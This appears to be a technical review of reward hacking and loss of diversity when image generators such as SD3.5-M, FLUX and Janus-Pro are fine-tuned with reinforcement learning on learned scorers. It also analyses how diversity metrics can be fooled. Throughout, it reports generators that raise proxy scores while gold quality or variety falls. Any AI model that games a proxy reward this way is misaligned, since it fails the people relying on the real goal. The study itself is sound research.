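| GenEval rules | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| PickScore | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |

Training on the first two rewards lowered every measure of quality. Neither reward depends on how attractive or realistic an image is, so training on them does not reward the generator for preserving those qualities.

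Wang and colleagues repeated the three tasks without a KL penalty and tracked a proxy score and a gold score during training. For the final comparison, the gold score is the average of the generator's HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, each divided by the base model's score, so the base model has a gold score of 1.

| Generator and method | Proxy | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
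| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | Text accuracy | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text accuracy | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 |

On GenEval and text, the gold score dropped sharply as the proxy rose. The exact size of the drop relative to the base model's score means little because ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary. The direction is more reliable because all three gold scores fell in all four of these runs. The two Flow-GRPO teams share several members, but *GARDO* (2025) also reports that training Flow-GRPO on text accuracy harms image quality.

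Training on PickScore instead raised the gold score well above the base model's. Wang and colleagues describe the reward hacking in this run as relatively minor. *GARDO* counts a run as reward hacking only if its true reward falls below the base model's, and the PickScore run would not qualify by the composite score. One likely reason for the higher gold score is that PickScore was trained to predict which pictures people prefer, so it measures something close to the goal.

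The scorers may also overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest that quality held up in their PickScore run because PickScore resembles the judges. HPS v2 and ImageReward, two of the gold scorers, may share PickScore's blind spots. The images from Wang and colleagues' PickScore run support this suspicion. Different random seeds gave nearly identical faces, and bodies had distorted proportions, yet the composite gold score rose by 16%.

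In the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images on the GenEval and text tasks, and clearly preferred the output of a corrected algorithm to that of the original. They did not compare either output with the base model's, so their ratings don't show how far training had lowered quality.

### When the limit on updates fails

The correction addresses a fault in the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues noticed that the limit on ρ wasn't working for images with positive advantages. Let Δμ be the difference between the old and new predicted means at a denoising step, σ the noise level, Δt the step size and ε the random noise in the draw. Then

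log ρ = −|Δμ|² / (2σ²Δt) − (Δμ · ε) / (σ√Δt)

The second term averages to zero, but the first is negative whenever the model has changed, so log ρ is negative on average. In the Flow-GRPO runs, none of the ratios exceeded the upper limit of 1 + ε, where ε is the clipping width. Some fell below the lower limit, almost all at the final step. The algorithm therefore held back some updates that made low-scoring images less likely, but none that made high-scoring images more likely.

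After Wang and colleagues re-centred the ratios and evened out the updates across denoising steps, SD3.5-M reached about the same proxy scores, with gold scores of 0.89 on GenEval and 0.99 on text. On FLUX.1-dev, both gold scores rose to 1.02. They also lowered the learning rate, so the limit on ρ may not explain all of the improvement, although re-centring the ratios alone slowed the decline. The same proxy score can therefore come with different amounts of damage. Even with better clipping, the gold score for the GenEval run on SD3.5-M was well below the base model's, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can't remove hacking caused by the reward itself.

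### Four rewards for one generator

Hong and colleagues compared different kinds of reward on a single generator, Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token, as a language model generates text. Each token is an action, and reinforcement learning works much as it does when the actions are denoising steps.

The researchers trained the model for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, representing human preference.
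- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Hong and colleagues tracked eight metrics during training and found that each reward mostly improved its own family of metrics. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but object correctness and agreement with the prompt fell. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did roughly the reverse, with the aesthetic score, HPS and DeQA all falling. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains but didn't remove their individual biases.

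Metrics did not always improve when the generator was trained on a reward from the same family. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, even HPS, the one most closely related to it. VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently either. The published curves for the HPS run stop at 1,200 steps, shortly before its metrics began to collapse.

The final benchmark results are more encouraging than the training curves. On WISE, whose prompts require some general knowledge, GPT-4o graded the images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Hong and colleagues tested Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

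| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

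Every reward improved every grade for the small model. Training the large model on HPS made its images prettier but less realistic and less faithful, as one would expect from over-optimisation. The small model started from much lower grades, so even a crude reward may have corrected real faults. Training the small model on Grounding DINO lowered its score from the aesthetic predictor but raised its aesthetic grade from GPT-4o, and without human ratings it is unclear which measure was more accurate.

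### Faults that the scorers overlook

Hong and colleagues saw what they call structural artefacts under all four rewards, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and merged objects such as a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers detect such faults, they collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt. People had labelled one image in each pair as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

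| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in 118 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Training a generator on this predictor may therefore encourage artefacts, perhaps because flawed images in this collection tend to have some other feature that raises the score.

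Grounding DINO and ORM, by contrast, usually gave both images the same score. When they did prefer one, it was the clean image about three-quarters of the time. GRPO gives two images with equal rewards equal advantages, so training on these scores mostly neither rewards nor penalises artefacts.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own addition. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

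ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure improves the question without further training the model. It collects images that the model misjudged, uses a language model to diagnose the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that best separate clean from flawed images. The final question lists things to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The procedure needs only about 200 labelled images. If those overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy overstates how well the method works on new images.

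Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised the realism grade given by GPT-4o in every setting, at both model sizes. When the reward included HPS, the grade rose from 0.452 to 0.576 for the small model and from 0.475 to 0.661 for the large one. In every setting with HPS, however, adding ArtifactReward lowered the aesthetic grade, for example from 0.653 to 0.582 for the large model. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. Vision-language models judged the images on this and the paper's other benchmarks, and they may miss some of the same flaws as ArtifactReward, so human raters still need to confirm the gain in realism.

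It is also unclear how many of the artefacts came from training. None of the existing rewards meaningfully raised ArtifactReward's score, which shows that they failed to remove artefacts. Showing that the rewards caused artefacts would require a clear fall in score from the base model. Hong and colleagues report only a small fall for HPS on EvalAlign, a benchmark that grades how plausible images are, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the small model and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the large one.

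### Telling the scorer from the picture

Other faults differ from scorer to scorer. Training on HPS typically over-saturates colours, and in Janus-Pro this persisted when Grounding DINO was part of the reward. Clark and colleagues found in 2023 that HPS v2 made Stable Diffusion's images more colourful and less photorealistic. They used a different generator and gradient training instead of reinforcement learning, so the scorer is the most likely cause in both cases.

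The aesthetic predictor favours a fixed artistic style. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on it, naturalistic animal pictures turned into drawings. The predictor probably learned to associate an artistic look with quality, because the images people rated highest in its training data were mostly artworks. When Clark and colleagues combined this predictor with PickScore and HPS v2, the generator sometimes added rich detail to pictures whose prompts specified a simple style. But the training also helped with content, as the generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the base model followed it less than half the time.

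Rewards for matching the prompt tend to simplify the scene. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM gave plain compositions centred on the requested objects, presumably making them easier to recognise. Similarly, when Black and colleagues rewarded images that a vision-language model described in words close to the prompt, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the vision-language model may recognise simple cartoons more easily, and that the generator may also have learned to associate animals doing human activities with illustrations.

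When the reward was for accurate text, writing gradually came to dominate the images. Wang and colleagues saw quality deteriorate quickly from about the middle of training, until the generator produced correct words but matched little of the rest of the prompt. Its early denoising steps fixed a simple layout too soon, and its late steps left noise that the base model would have removed. The DanceGRPO runs on FLUX.1-dev also produced horizontal and vertical stripes. There is no obvious reason why any scorer in these experiments would reward stripes, so they may come from the training method.

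## Why does optimising a score make images more alike?

Wang and colleagues' PickScore run produced nearly identical faces, and nothing in the reward discouraged this. A scorer rates one image at a time, so the average score of a set doesn't measure how much the images differ. If one of a hundred lighthouse pictures scores higher than the rest, replacing the other ninety-nine with copies of it gives the highest average possible with those pictures.

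### The distribution that training aims for

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model makes image x for a prompt, r(x) the image's score, and q the distribution of images after training. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

(average of r(x) under q) − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p)

A larger λ means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) finds the best possible q. Define the tilted distribution

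p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) under q, the objective can be rearranged into

(1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when q equals the tilted distribution p_λ and positive otherwise, so p_λ is the unique optimum.

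Z cancels when we compare two images:

p_λ(x) / p_λ(y) = [p(x) / p(y)] · exp(λ (r(x) − r(y)))

As λ grows, the probability of any image below the top score shrinks towards zero relative to that of the images that reach it, even if their scores differ only slightly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) notes that with a common penalty weight of 0.001, which makes λ equal to 1,000, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies an output's odds by more than 10⁴³.

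Suppose a generator makes three kinds of image for a prompt, with base shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The last column of the table gives the effective number of kinds, the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ s log s), where s is each kind's share. It equals 3 when all three kinds are equally common and 1 when only one is left.

| λ | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 1 | Average score | Effective number of kinds |
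|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

Variety rises slightly at λ = 1 because the highest-scoring kind of image was initially the rarest. It then falls, mostly during the last third of the gain in score.

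The table would stay the same even if people judged the three kinds to be worth exactly 0, 0.5 and 1, as the scorer does. A loss of variety therefore doesn't prove that the score is faulty, although users who wanted a varied set may still be worse off.

### Is the collapse inevitable?

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer a proof that reward hacking is inevitable without regularisation. They consider training with no KL penalty, so the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier β for that constraint, the objective becomes

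∫ p(x) · (r(x) − β) dx + β

Here p is the distribution being optimised. Any image that scores below β should get zero probability, and any image that scores above β would get unlimited probability. So β must equal the highest score, and only images with that score get any probability. If there is exactly one such image, the generator should make it every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already criticised pure reward maximisation for language models because it leads to this kind of collapse.

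The conclusion is narrower than the word "inevitable" suggests. Jena and colleagues define reward hacking in this proof as a model producing only a very small subset of images. They don't show that those images are bad, and even a generator that always returned the best possible picture would count as hacked. This definition partly explains why they disagree with Clark and colleagues, who blamed reward hacking on deficiencies in existing rewards. A better scorer can prevent ugly or unfaithful images, but according to the proof it can't preserve variety if a single image still scores highest.

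Clark and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly disables parts of the scorer during training, but the images collapsed even at dropout rates above 95%. Jena and colleagues explain that this happens because averaging the score over the random choices produces another fixed score, which has its own highest-scoring image.

The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. Real generators can't put all their probability on one exact picture, and developers stop training early. Jena and colleagues still saw a severe loss of variety when they used DRaFT with LoRA, a method that restricts training to small, structured changes in the weights.

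If several images share the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, including an even one. The proof excludes scores that are flat at the top, such as a rule that gives full marks to every picture with three apples. A generator can maximise such a reward without losing any variety among correct pictures.

A KL penalty changes the optimum to the tilted distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes this as preventing mode collapse, because every outcome the base model can produce keeps a nonzero probability. But that probability can be very small. At λ = 10 in the example, the lowest-scoring kind appears about once in 9,000 images, so a user who generates a hundred will almost certainly not see it.

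### Competition between kinds of image

The inevitability proof describes the end of training and leaves out the route. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the route with the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing populations. They divide a generator's output for a prompt into modes, such as different compositions or styles. If mode k has weight w_k and average score r̄_k, its weight changes as

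dw_k/dt = w_k · (r̄_k − average score over all modes)

A mode becomes more common while it scores above the current average. As higher-scoring modes spread, that average rises and some modes that were growing become rarer, until only the highest-scoring one remains.

If each mode's average score stays fixed, the solution is

w_k(t) ∝ w_k(0) · exp(r̄_k · t)

This is the tilted distribution with training time t in place of λ, so the rows of the table also describe successive moments in a run without a KL penalty. In this idealised model, GRPO's division by the spread of scores changes how fast the distribution moves through these stages, but not the stages themselves. The division also keeps updates large when the remaining images are almost equally good, which *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls an "illusory advantage".

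The argument assumes that there is a single best mode and that the modes and their average scores stay fixed. It also assumes that training adjusts each mode's probability separately, but a generator's parameters affect many modes at once. And it can't explain why the relative probability of two modes with equal scores would change, because the equation keeps it constant.

Liu, Huang and colleagues used the argument to design a different reward. For each prompt, they group the images by visual similarity and give every image a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of its group. If 15 of 16 images are similar, the outlier's bonus is about four times that of each of the others. The bonus favours rare modes, but it can't reward a mode that no longer appears in the sample.

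They also changed the penalty for drift. They made images share part of the denoising process and found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety. The usual KL penalty divides by the noise variance, which is largest in those steps, so the penalty is weakest when the layout is decided. Their replacement drops the division and applies only to the first four steps.

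The combined method produced images 14% to 19% more diverse than Flow-GRPO's in three tests, two on SD3.5-M and one on FLUX.1-dev, with quality scores at least as high. The tests measured diversity with DreamSim, a model of human similarity judgments that the combined method also uses to group images. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty because the penalty slowed the improvement in quality.

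*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a rival method and, in testing it, also compared DiverseGRPO with the base models. On SD3.5-M with PickScore as the reward, DreamSim diversity was 0.65 for the base model, 0.38 after ordinary GRPO and 0.44 after DiverseGRPO. DiverseGRPO therefore recovered about 23% of the lost diversity, and about 8% when HPS v2 was the reward. It also reached higher rewards than ordinary GRPO in both cases, so the extra diversity did not lower the score.

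### Real merit and favoured styles

Both arguments apply whatever causes the differences in score. Some images may score higher because they are better. A generator becomes less varied when it stops making blurred pictures or six-fingered hands, but few users would object to that.

When tastes differ, optimising a score can make images more alike even if the scorer is accurate about average taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer paintings to photographs for a prompt, and a Bradley-Terry scorer learns this exactly, giving paintings a score log 1.5 higher. If the base model makes both equally often, weighting its images by exp(λ × score) gives odds of 1.5^λ to 1 in favour of paintings. Paintings then make up 88% of the images at λ = 5 and 98% at λ = 10, so the 40% of people who prefer photographs rarely get one.

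A second cause is a scorer that favours one style beyond its merit. If the score is merit plus a style bonus b, tilting multiplies that style's odds by exp(λb) even when its pictures are no better. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) gives an example from inpainting, where a model fills in missing parts of a picture. Training on HPS v2 led one model to very bright light, intricate detail and vivid colour, whereas PickScore favoured dim light, simple compositions and muted colour, so the two scorers can't both be measuring the same merit.

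For faces, bias is hard to separate from taste. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that PickScore, HPS v2.1 and HPSv3 give higher scores to more attractive faces for the caption "a photo of a face". The pattern appeared only in scorers trained on human preferences, not in the two controls, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor. It was weakest in ImageReward, where it disappeared with a more detailed caption. Annotators may like those pictures more, but attractiveness is not part of the prompt, and training a generator on such a score could push it towards one type of face.

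### How equally good images disappear

The third cause is the training process. In the tilted distribution, images with equal scores are as likely relative to each other as they were in the base model, but training can still make the model stop producing some of them.

Chance alone can start the process. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) describes a toy model with 300 possible responses, including two sets of 20 correct ones. Both sets had the same reward and the same starting probability, but GRPO made their probabilities diverge, generally by more when it sampled fewer responses at each step. A set that happens to supply more of the samples gets more reinforcement, so it supplies more samples the next time.

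In a second experiment, where some sets started out smaller, 832 of 900 runs reached a point where one set was expected to supply less than one sample per group. This happened within 1,000 steps, and only 2.6% of those runs recovered over the next 200. *TMPO* (2026), which studies diffusion models, explains that recovery is hard because an image's advantage depends on its score and not on how rare it has become, so nothing in the reward makes a vanishing mode more common again. A KL penalty should do so, but Liu, Li and colleagues note that in practice it acts only on images the current model still produces.

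Unequal starting shares can have the same effect without any chance. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse ordinary gradient ascent on a model with one adjustable number per outcome. If aᵢ is the score of outcome i minus the current average, then

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

When two outcomes have equal, above-average scores, the more common one's share grows relative to the other's. For example, suppose two good kinds both score 1 and have shares of 0.3 and 0.2, while a bad kind scores 0 and has a share of 0.5. The odds between the good kinds start at 1.5 to 1. Solving the equations gives odds of about 4.8 to 1 when the bad kind has shrunk to 1%, and 13 to 1 when it reaches 0.1%. Under the replicator equation, the odds would have stayed at 1.5 to 1. The difference arises because, as *Neural Replicator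 Dynamics* (2019) explains, the replicator equation corresponds to natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step to account for the current probabilities.

An image generator doesn't have a separate number for each picture, so these results show that ties can break but don't predict how fast. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism in flow models. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to the form of KL divergence that policy gradients implicitly minimise, which they think favours a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this form drops peaks only when the model is too restricted to fit them all, and that a flexible model can match a target with several peaks. Image generators are flexible but not unlimited, so theory alone doesn't settle which explanation applies to them.

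Tan and colleagues also found that the entropy of each step, which researchers use to check whether a language model's outputs are narrowing, does not reveal narrowing in a flow model. Training moves the mean of each denoising step but not the size of the added noise, so the entropy of each step stays constant while the finished pictures grow more alike.

### Telling the causes apart

The three causes predict different results when someone compares the kinds of image that disappeared with those that survived.

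| Check | Real merit | Scorer bias | Training dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the lost kinds in the base model's images | Lower | Lower | About equal |
| Blind human ratings of the lost kinds | Lower | About equal | About equal |
| Training on an unrelated scorer | Same kinds survive | Different kinds survive | No systematic change |
| Repeating the run with new seeds or larger groups | Same kinds survive | Same kinds survive | Survivors or variety may change |

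Human ratings are the most important check for bias, because two scorers trained on similar data may share a preference. Minimising the score, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did with HPS, helps to separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of the optimisation procedure. The seed check can miss the head-start effect that Sinha and colleagues describe, because the most common kind of image would win with every seed. If that effect is the cause, the kinds that disappear should be the ones that were already rarer in the base model, even though they score equally well.

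Another way to test the effect of training dynamics is to change the algorithm and keep the scorer. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a variant called LOOP on an aesthetic score. For all four animal prompts tested, PPO gave the least varied images, while LOOP with four samples per prompt reached a higher score with more variety. At least some of PPO's loss of variety was therefore not needed to reach its score. Using more samples per prompt improved both score and variety, as expected from the sampling explanation, though four prompts are a small test.

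For a more exact comparison with the tilted distribution, one can draw many images from the base model, weight each by exp(λr), and choose λ so that the weighted average score matches the trained generator's. In the three-kinds example, an average score of 0.93 should leave 11% of images in the middle kind. Suppose a trained generator has the same average but produces 7% of its images in the worst kind, none in the middle and 93% in the best. Score differences can't explain why it lost the middle kind but kept a worse one. The method needs base images that score as high as the trained generator's. After heavy training there may be almost none, and a few images would then have nearly all the weight.

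## How is image diversity measured, and what can fool the measures?

Researchers summarise the diversity of a set of images as a number, and their choice of measure can determine whether a training run seems to have caused a collapse in diversity. Most measures use vectors from an image encoder. Some compare the generated images with one another, and others compare them with reference images, usually real photographs.

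### Average distance between pictures

The simplest measure is the mean pairwise distance. For n images and a distance d,

mean distance = [2 / (n(n−1))] · Σ over pairs i < j of d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With features from CLIP, DINO or DreamSim, d is usually 1 minus the cosine of the two vectors. LPIPS instead compares the activations of a neural network at matching positions in the two pictures:

d(x, y) = Σ over layers l of the average over positions of |wₗ ⊙ (xₗ − yₗ)|²

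Here xₗ and yₗ are the normalised activations in layer l, wₗ holds learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. LPIPS was trained on human judgements of low-level distortions, and DreamSim on judgements of generated images with higher-level differences, according to *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026). Because LPIPS compares images position by position, moving a lighthouse from the left of an image to the right can count as a large change.

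Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, use the mean LPIPS and DreamSim distances to detect diversity collapse after reward fine-tuning. But an average can hide duplicates. Suppose one set contains four different images, with a distance of 2/3 between every pair. A second set contains two unrelated images, each appearing twice, with a distance of 1 between unrelated images and 0 between duplicates. The mean distance is 2/3 in both sets.

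### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that separates these cases. It starts from an n × n matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of images, with 1 for an image compared with itself. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and replace the shares in the formula for the effective number of kinds, so nobody has to sort the images into kinds first. The score is n when the images are completely dissimilar and 1 when they are all identical.

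For four images that all have the same pairwise similarity s, K/4 has one eigenvalue of (1 + 3s)/4 and three of (1 − s)/4.

| Similarity s | Largest eigenvalue | Other three | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 each | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 each | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.025 each | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 each | 1 |

In the example with duplicates, the Vendi score is 3.5 for the evenly spread set and 2 for the duplicated set. Friedman and Dieng found a similar conflict between the two measures when they compared models that generate molecules. One model was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but the least diverse by Vendi score, because it produced clusters of nearly identical molecules.

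### Comparing with reference images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which worsened in the ImageNet search experiments, has this formula:

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, the subscripts r and g mark the reference and generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula becomes (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the reference spread is 2, a generator with the right mean but a spread of 1 has an FID of 1. A generator with the right spread but a mean that is off by 1 also has an FID of 1. You therefore can't tell from FID whether training narrowed the output or only changed its style.

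*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023) lists two generators for which people had the same error rate (39%) in telling real images from generated ones. Their Fréchet distances, computed with DINOv2 features, were 327 and 306. The second generator also had higher recall (0.51 against 0.44), so greater variety may explain part of its lower distance.

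Recall is meant to measure variety on its own. Each generated image is the centre of a sphere in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere. It is easy to inflate because an isolated generated image has a large sphere. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) show in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that unrealistic but varied images can raise recall without resembling any of the real images inside their spheres.

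Their alternative, coverage, draws the spheres around the reference images instead:

coverage = share of reference images whose sphere contains at least one generated image

Even a perfect generator is not expected to reach 100% coverage. With equal numbers of generated and reference images, its expected coverage approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ as the sets grow, or about 97% for k = 5. With 10,000 reference images, only 1,000 generated ones and the same k, Naeem and colleagues' exact formula gives 38%. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only when k and both sample sizes match.

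*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested diversity measures on simulated data with known answers. Recall and coverage each passed 5 of 14 checks of whether they behave as a diversity measure should. One check gradually shrank nine of ten clusters at the same time, much as reward training makes lower-scoring kinds of image rarer. Coverage passed this check but recall failed it, probably because a few remaining generated points with large spheres can keep recall high when a cluster has almost disappeared.

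These checks isolate faults but don't show how often the faults matter for real pictures. Some results are also unstable. When *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) repeated the tests with different random seeds, seven pass-or-fail results differed from the originals.

Reference-based measures also work poorly for single prompts, because few prompts have thousands of matching photographs. The base model's images can serve as the reference instead. Coverage then estimates how much of the base model's range remains after training, including any bad images it made.

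### Variety of what?

A generator can lose variety within each prompt while its output as a whole still looks varied. Friedman and Dieng prove a rule that shows how. Suppose images for different prompts have zero similarity and each of m prompts has the same number of images. Then

Vendi score of the whole pool = m × geometric mean of the prompts' own Vendi scores

With 100 prompts and a score of 3 for each, the pooled images score 300. If the model then makes only one picture for each prompt, the pool still scores 100. Someone looking only at the pool would see lighthouses, dogs and kitchens, and might not notice that each prompt now gives the same picture every time.

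Variety across prompts can also fall while variety within each prompt stays the same. Suppose a base model makes watercolours for a garden prompt and grainy photographs for a detective prompt, and training turns both into glossy digital paintings. Poses and layouts may still vary as much as before within each prompt. A measure that pools images from both prompts could detect the shared style, but the difference in subject may affect the image features more and mask it.

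A set of images of doctors can vary in clothing, pose and background while every doctor is a white man. Variety should therefore be measured along a named attribute, such as style, layout, age or ethnicity. *DIMCIM* (2025) also distinguishes between the attributes a generator varies by default and those it can produce when a prompt requests them. A generator that never draws a green apple for "an apple" may still draw one for "a green apple", but users who don't think to ask for green won't see it.

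Khanuja and colleagues measured overall variety and variety along a requested attribute on the same images. They measured variety along the attribute with TPIPS, a similarity model by Wang, Nitzan and colleagues that rates how alike two pictures are in an aspect described in words. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, converted into ordinary Vendi scores for sets of four images. CADS increases variety by adding noise to the prompt's vector during generation, while T-DIG rewrites the prompt to vary the requested attribute.

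| Method | Requested attribute (TPIPS) | Overall (DINO) | Overall (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| CADS | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| T-DIG, default strength | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

CADS produced more variety overall but less of the kind users had requested. T-DIG was trained to maximise TPIPS variety, so its lead in the first column would be weak evidence alone, but human ratings support it. Across four generators, people gave T-DIG's sets average scores of 7.4 to 8.3 out of 10 for variety along the requested attribute, and CADS's sets 3.9 to 5.1.

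### Failures that count as variety

Most distance measures rate pure noise as extremely varied, since no two noisy images match. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. Milder faults also raise measured diversity, because a botched hand or an off-prompt object makes an image differ from its neighbours.

Suppose a base model makes 20 images for a prompt. Sixteen are good and fall evenly into four layouts, and the other four are failures that resemble nothing else. If images with the same layout count as identical and all other pairs as unrelated, the Vendi score is 6.6. If training removes the failures and keeps the four layouts equally common, the score falls by 39%, to 4, even though users have lost nothing they would want.

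A diversity score can also rise when a generator loses good layouts and gains artefacts. In an extreme case, Khanuja and colleagues trained their prompt rewriter to maximise only TPIPS variety. The normalised diversity score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but VQAScore fell from 0.865 to 0.228 because the images no longer followed the prompt. A smaller effect of this kind may contribute to CADS's high overall variety in the table above, since CADS scored 5.94 on HPSv3, compared with 7.57 for ordinary sampling.

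### Choosing the encoder and the sample

A diversity measure based on CLIP is a poor check on a reward based on CLIP because it may miss real losses of diversity. Suppose a base model sometimes puts a red ball to the left of a blue one and sometimes to the right, and after training it produces only one of these arrangements. CLIP often fails to link colours to objects, so its vectors for the two arrangements may be close together, in which case losing one arrangement would barely change the measure.

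The measure can also exaggerate a loss of diversity. A CLIP reward pulls all the image vectors for a prompt towards the same text vector. If each image vector has a cosine of c with the text vector, and their remaining components are unrelated, any two images have a cosine of c². Raising c from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore increases their similarity from 0.09 to 0.25, even if the images are otherwise as varied as before. Real image vectors have more in common than this, but the pull still makes them more similar.

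DINO is trained without captions, so its features are a better choice for measuring diversity when images have been optimised against a CLIP-type score. DreamSim is less independent of such scores, since its standard version combines DINO with CLIP-type encoders. Any encoder can also become unreliable on unfamiliar images. Naeem and colleagues found that encoders trained on ImageNet photographs behave unexpectedly on data far from natural images, such as sound spectrograms. Heavily optimised images may drift far enough from photographs to cause a similar problem.

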